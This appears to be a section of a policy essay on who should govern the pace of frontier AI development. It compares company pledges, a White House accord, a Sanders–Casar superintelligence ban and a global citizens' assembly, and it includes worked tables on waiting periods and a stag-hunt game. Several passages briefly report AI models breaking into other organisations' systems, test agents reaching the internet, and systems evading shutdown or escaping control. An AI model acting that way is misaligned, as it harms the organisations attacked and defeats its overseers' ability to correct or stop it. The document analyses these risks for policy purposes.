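The deepest disagreement is over whether to fear the owners of AI companies or the state more. Ackerman considers the owners an oligarchy, and Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* argues that only the state has comparable power. Thierer fears the state because governments have often used control over communications for censorship and propaganda. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* describes AI that obeys politicians as the greatest danger. The Cato Institute (2026) thinks Sanders's plan and Trump's deals both risk this, despite their different motives.

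A state can imprison people, tax them and send an army against them, which no company can do, and a state is much harder to leave than a company. The worst abuses of concentrated power have come from governments, so history gives more reason to worry about states than about companies. But a democratic state also has restraints that companies lack, such as elections, a constitution and courts. The comparison could change if a government came to depend on one company's AI models for its army, tax collection and courts, because it could then no longer credibly threaten to punish that company.

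Supporters and opponents of public ownership both fear a merger between AI companies and the state. Thierer quotes David Sacks, whom he describes as Trump's AI czar, warning that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. Ackerman objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security services. Thierer wants to keep the state out of the companies, while Ackerman wants the state to absorb them. Absorbing them would end their political influence, but it would also remove organisations that could refuse the state's orders.

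Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows a check on government that public ownership could remove. A private company refused to help with mass surveillance, and the government had to make its threats where courts, journalists and Congress could see them. In a government laboratory, an official could have given employees the same order in secret. Defenders of public control can fairly object that unelected executives should not decide what the military may do, and that other executives might have agreed. Congress could answer both concerns by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, which would bind the Pentagon regardless of who owned the models.

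Under Sanders's bill, the outcome of such a dispute would depend on the Commission. With half of Anthropic's votes and about half of its board, the Commission could have backed the company's refusal with public authority. It could also have sided with the Pentagon, since the President appoints the Commission's members and one of them must represent public safety or national security. In that dispute, the safeguards on appointing and dismissing members would matter more than the size of the public's stake.

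## Who decides how fast AI is developed

Whoever sets the pace of AI development decides when a company may start training a more capable model, how long it must test the model, and when it may release the model or use it to build the next one. A public body could make these decisions without owning the companies, much as the Atomic Energy Commission licensed private reactors after 1954. Companies now make them, "on schedules the public does not set and cannot see", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026).

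Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and cancelled the release of its next model. Anthropic has since postponed the main training of its own next model from November 2026 to January 2027.

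*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. Depending on the wording, between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls do not settle who should slow it down, and four current proposals differ on this.

| Who decides | On what evidence | With what enforcement | How the decision can change |
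|---|---|---|---|
| The companies | Their own tests, with some outside evaluators | None from outside | The company changes its mind |
| The President, through a voluntary accord | Company controls and outside auditors | None in law | The President or a company drops it |
| Congress, through a ban and a new agency | The agency's monitoring of advanced models | Dissolution of companies, prison for individuals | Congress passes another act |
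| A global citizens' assembly | Public deliberation and independent inspection | Loss of reputation and of access to shared work | A later assembly revises it |

### What the companies do and what they ask for

On 30 November 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

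OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. For each word or part of a word in a test text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the one that actually comes next, and the score is:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would score 8, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The measure takes little compute, and every company could run it on the same text. But it may miss abilities that a model gains in later training, such as using tools to break into a computer. Language models have also predicted the next word better than people for years, so the score doesn't measure how far a model exceeds people at other tasks. OpenAI would use other tests alongside it, according to A News.

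Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They leave it to society to decide how far AI should surpass human intelligence. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, Altman and Brockman wrote in 2023 that the limits should be democratically determined, but three years later they have not named a body to make that decision.

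In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further and separates what his company has chosen to do from what he wants Congress to require. The table draws on Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data.

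| Decision | Anthropic's voluntary step | Amodei's request for law |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a new model | Pre-training postponed by at least six weeks | Risk assessment before training, and official power to block it |
| Using a new model to improve the next | A trial wait of 14 days | A wait of about 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
| Outside checks | Assessment by METR | Evaluators with access like an employee's, and compulsory testing |
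| Release | General release of new frontier models paused | Official power to block a model that poses unacceptable risks |

The federal rules would be a minimum, and in many areas states could add stricter ones. A company that obeyed the rules could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. The voluntary steps are partial, since Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects during the delay. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is transferring more than 100 others.

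The waiting period is meant to control recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with less and less human help. Its effect would be small at first, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. It would matter much more if AI could do all the work. Suppose that each model needed ten days to build the next, and that only the newest model was good enough to do it. The waiting period would then limit how many generations could follow one another in a year:

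| Waiting period | Generations a year |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| 14 days | 15 |
| 60 days | 5 |
| 90 days | Between 3 and 4 |

Anthropic's rule would allow a new generation of models about every three and a half weeks, which would leave people little time to study each one. A legally required wait of 90 days would give them more time. Neither rule limits how much more capable each generation may be, so an agency would also need the power to block a model that was too large an advance over the last one.

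Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that established companies with large legal departments would write the rules and shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also objects that Dario Amodei discusses at length how to make AI trustworthy but not how to make sure the officials with power over it are trustworthy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts with little argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

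Investors apparently saw no threat in the essay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, eleven days after the company went public, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The shares may have risen for other reasons, but there is no sign in the share price that Anthropic's caution cost its owners much.

The companies can answer that they are asking for laws because self-interest makes voluntary restraint unreliable. OpenAI says its September pause hurt it competitively. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Reuters interprets the difference between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends as a sign of the same competitive pressure. A law would apply to every frontier developer at once, and Amodei's version would let officials stop Anthropic's own models. Most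 start-ups would be exempt because the rules cover only companies at or near the frontier, but a newcomer that tried to reach the frontier would have to bear the cost of complying.

Without such a law, a company can withdraw its promises whenever it likes. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause or delay its models if they outpaced its safeguards, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company decided it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The exception applies in a close race, when a company would be most tempted to cut corners on safety.

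### The White House accord

President Trump has preferred to let AI companies set the pace, mainly because of competition with China. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". When Amodei first called for a slowdown, on 12 September 2026, Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated. His adviser David Sacks told the companies they were free to slow down on their own, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026).

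On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. Five days later he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026).

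An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, and a board committee can ask questions before the chief executive approves a training run. These measures could catch the kind of carelessness that let test agents reach the internet, but the company still decides how fast to develop AI. If an auditor reported that a model was unsafe and the company trained it anyway, the accord would give the government no power to intervene. In June, months before the accord, Amodei had already asked for more than this, including compulsory tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

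In the accord's defence, it was signed less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, faster than any bill could have passed. Trump, unlike any of the company heads, has won an election. The signatories include fierce rivals, and each can point to the others' signatures when its investors complain about the cost of safety work. A public promise can also acquire some legal weight, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers.

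That mandate is a reason for the President to have a say, but it doesn't give him the powers he lacks. He could get some of them through government contracts or export controls, without waiting for Congress. An arrangement that depends on one president's approval is also easy to undo. Trump could abandon the accord if he thought China was catching up, and his successor could ignore it from January 2029.

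### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would have Congress decide. They announced their bill on 3 September 2026, separately from Sanders's plan for public ownership of AI companies. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator had rules in place. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, list its main provisions:

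- Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence.
- Advanced AI development would stop until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models.
- The agency would monitor the most advanced models from development onwards, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of experts would advise it.
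- A company that broke or evaded the rules would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means that the state dissolves it. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.
- The United States would pursue treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

The definition of superintelligence is much broader than the usual one. It includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most writers would call such a system AGI. A court might decide that some existing models qualify, since they already match people at many kinds of intellectual work. A second test covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

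The sponsors' press release describes the scope differently, applying the ban to systems that *surpass* human intelligence and to those with dangerous abilities such as evading shutdown commands. In the summary, the agency would supervise the removal of such abilities, which implies that a company could keep the rest of the model. Congress would have to settle this difference, which matters a great deal to a developer facing dissolution.

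The pause has no fixed length because it ends only when the agency is ready, and new agencies can take years to get established. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. Senators could prolong the pause by delaying the confirmation of the AI agency's head in the same way, and a president could shorten it by rushing through weak rules. The President can normally fire the head of a cabinet-level agency, so much of the daily authority would return to the White House, though under a law that courts could enforce.

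Like Sanders's ownership bill, this one will lapse in January 2027. When Sanders and Casar announced it, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described its support as unclear. The Democratic victory in November improved its chances. Sanders has since urged the new majority to pass both the pause and the ban, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants Congress to act before 2027, according to Common Dreams. But many Democrats have not committed to a permanent ban, and Trump could veto one. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including many Republicans. Some Republicans may support the ban, since Sanders and the Trump ally Steve Bannon both already oppose data centres.

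A permanent ban could become a bad law if researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence. Congress would have to amend it, and opponents could block the amendment even after most experts agreed it was safe. The law would also bind only people and companies within reach of American courts. Amodei wrote in his November essay that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If China kept going, the United States could lose its lead during a pause longer than that.

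Supporters can reply that an unnecessary ban is much easier to undo than the creation of a system that escapes human control. They also dispute that China must be an obstacle. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, says that extinction would affect the Chinese too and that China shares the concern. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wants the United States to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate an international agreement with China.

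American law could help such negotiations. A president who has no power to stop American companies cannot credibly promise China that they will stop. With the Act in force, the president could offer to keep the pause for as long as China accepted a similar one. If the United States had already committed to a permanent ban, China would have less reason to accept, because it would get American restraint without giving anything in return.

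### Landemore's global assembly

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang call for a citizens' assembly to give ordinary people a direct role. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Landemore and Tang observe that AI companies cannot simply agree to slow down, because each fears that its rivals will continue. The US and Chinese governments are in the same position, and American companies use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

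They compare this to a stag hunt, a game theory scenario from a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can leave to catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he expects the others to leave. Made-up numbers show how this works for two governments. Each number is the value of the outcome to the government making the choice.

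| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Slowing down is therefore better when *p* is above two-thirds. If each government is confident enough that the other will slow down, both can choose to do so without a world authority forcing them.

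The result depends on how much a government values winning the race alone. If it valued that at 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and reassurance would no longer help. This would be a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang argue that the race is not one, because a temporary lead in a dangerous technology could ruin everyone, including the leader. A government would disagree if it expected to keep control of superintelligence and gain permanent military dominance from it. The case for the assembly therefore depends on persuading governments that such a victory is unlikely or too dangerous to seek.

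Landemore and Tang think confidence requires verification and a witness whom all sides trust. Evaluators inside the companies can provide some verification, but the companies hire these evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to trust the results. A representative assembly could be a more credible witness because no company or government would control it.

Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay from August 2026, describes how a global process could work in three stages:

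1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should not do. This could produce a draft set of principles within months.
2. People from many countries discuss the draft with one another online, and AI systems help to run the discussions.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, send their conclusions to a global assembly, which the United Nations would convene. It could approve, change or replace the earlier drafts.

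The companies have run smaller versions of the early stages. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow, then trained a model on those principles. Its answers were less biased than the standard model's in some areas. Meta held online discussions in 2022 with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. But a small team at Anthropic, advised by a few outside experts, wrote the new principles for Claude that the company published in January 2026. DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* warns that when companies run such exercises, they choose the questions and don't have to follow the results.

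Landemore also acknowledges that the chatbots summarising the public's answers in the first stage might distort them, because many AI models produce text reflecting values more extreme than those of the average person in the countries where researchers have surveyed opinion. People could correct the result in the later stages, but those would take years.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* describes assemblies as exceptionally well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but they work too slowly to diagnose an urgent technical problem. In setting the pace of AI development, an assembly could decide, for example, what chance of catastrophe would justify a halt, and independent experts could judge whether a model exceeded it. A later assembly could change the limit as people learned more.

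The assembly would have no army, budget or power to punish. Landemore compares its principles to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce and many governments violate. She expects countries that refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. Governments would have to cut off this access, so the assembly would still depend on them. The Irish and French assemblies she cites also depended on politicians to act on their proposals. Irish politicians put their assembly's recommendation on abortion to a referendum in 2018, and voters approved the change. The French government weakened or dropped many of its assembly's climate proposals.

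Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a national assembly of a hundred randomly chosen Americans who would serve for two years and select three sets of principles for AI models. Companies could ignore all three sets, but they would then be ineligible for federal contracts that required one of them. Frazier's plan concerns how models behave, but a government could also require contractors to observe a waiting period or meet a safety threshold that an assembly had chosen. Such requirements would work best on companies that relied heavily on government business.

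Others doubt that assemblies are the right focus. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* argues that the debate concentrates on deliberation and selection by lot, and favours an approach in which publics openly contest political questions. The history of atomic energy supports this view, since scientists defeated the War Department's bill in 1945 through lobbying and publicity, without an assembly.

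### Slowing development for decades

Voluntary company measures would not spread AI development over decades. Anthropic's delay lasts weeks, and Amodei considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". According to Eunews, he also wrote in September that companies in democracies could not slow down by more than America's lead over China, which he estimates at a year at most. His proposed waiting period would not spread the work over decades either, because with a 90-day wait, the AI systems in the earlier example could still build more than 30 generations in ten years. The White House accord has no limit that would last even that long.

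Safety thresholds could slow development for much longer, because they depend on evidence instead of a date. If researchers needed thirty years to learn how to monitor superintelligence, the companies would have to wait thirty years. OpenAI's plan and Amodei's last principle, which lets officials block models that lack matching safeguards, both allow for such a wait in theory, but competitors would press officials hard to accept weaker evidence. The Sanders and Casar ban would last until Congress repealed it. A series of citizens' assemblies could renew public consent. All of these approaches would need foreign governments to observe similar limits.

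The United States and China would have to agree first, since they have the most advanced developers. Some company heads say they would accept such an agreement. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would pause too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the U.S. government to back an international slowdown.

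Amodei's approach could make this harder. He wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, partly because a wider American lead would give it more bargaining power. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "vicious competition". If China were behind, its government would also be reluctant to accept a limit that kept it behind. It would probably want something in return, such as access to American models or an end to some chip controls.

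The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a useful precedent because most of the world's states have observed its limits for more than fifty years. It took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear material, and the members review the treaty every five years. But the treaty allowed five countries to keep their nuclear weapons, which others still resent, and North Korea announced its withdrawal and then built nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would need inspectors whom both Washington and Beijing trusted, a common test for when a model crossed a limit, and penalties that did not require the offending state's consent.

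An agreement to limit AI training for decades would have to adapt as AI became cheaper to build. Suppose states banned training runs above 10^27 operations, the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty, and better methods cut the computing needed for the same capability to a third each year. After ten years, a developer could train an equally capable model with about 1.7 × 10^22 operations, less than a three-hundredth of what the larger Apertus model required. Far more states, companies and perhaps individuals could then train the models the limit was meant to prevent. A halt on large training runs would probably slow the improvement in methods, but it would not end it. The agreement would therefore have to lower its computing limit repeatedly and might also have to restrict some research, which inspectors would find much harder to monitor than a large data centre.
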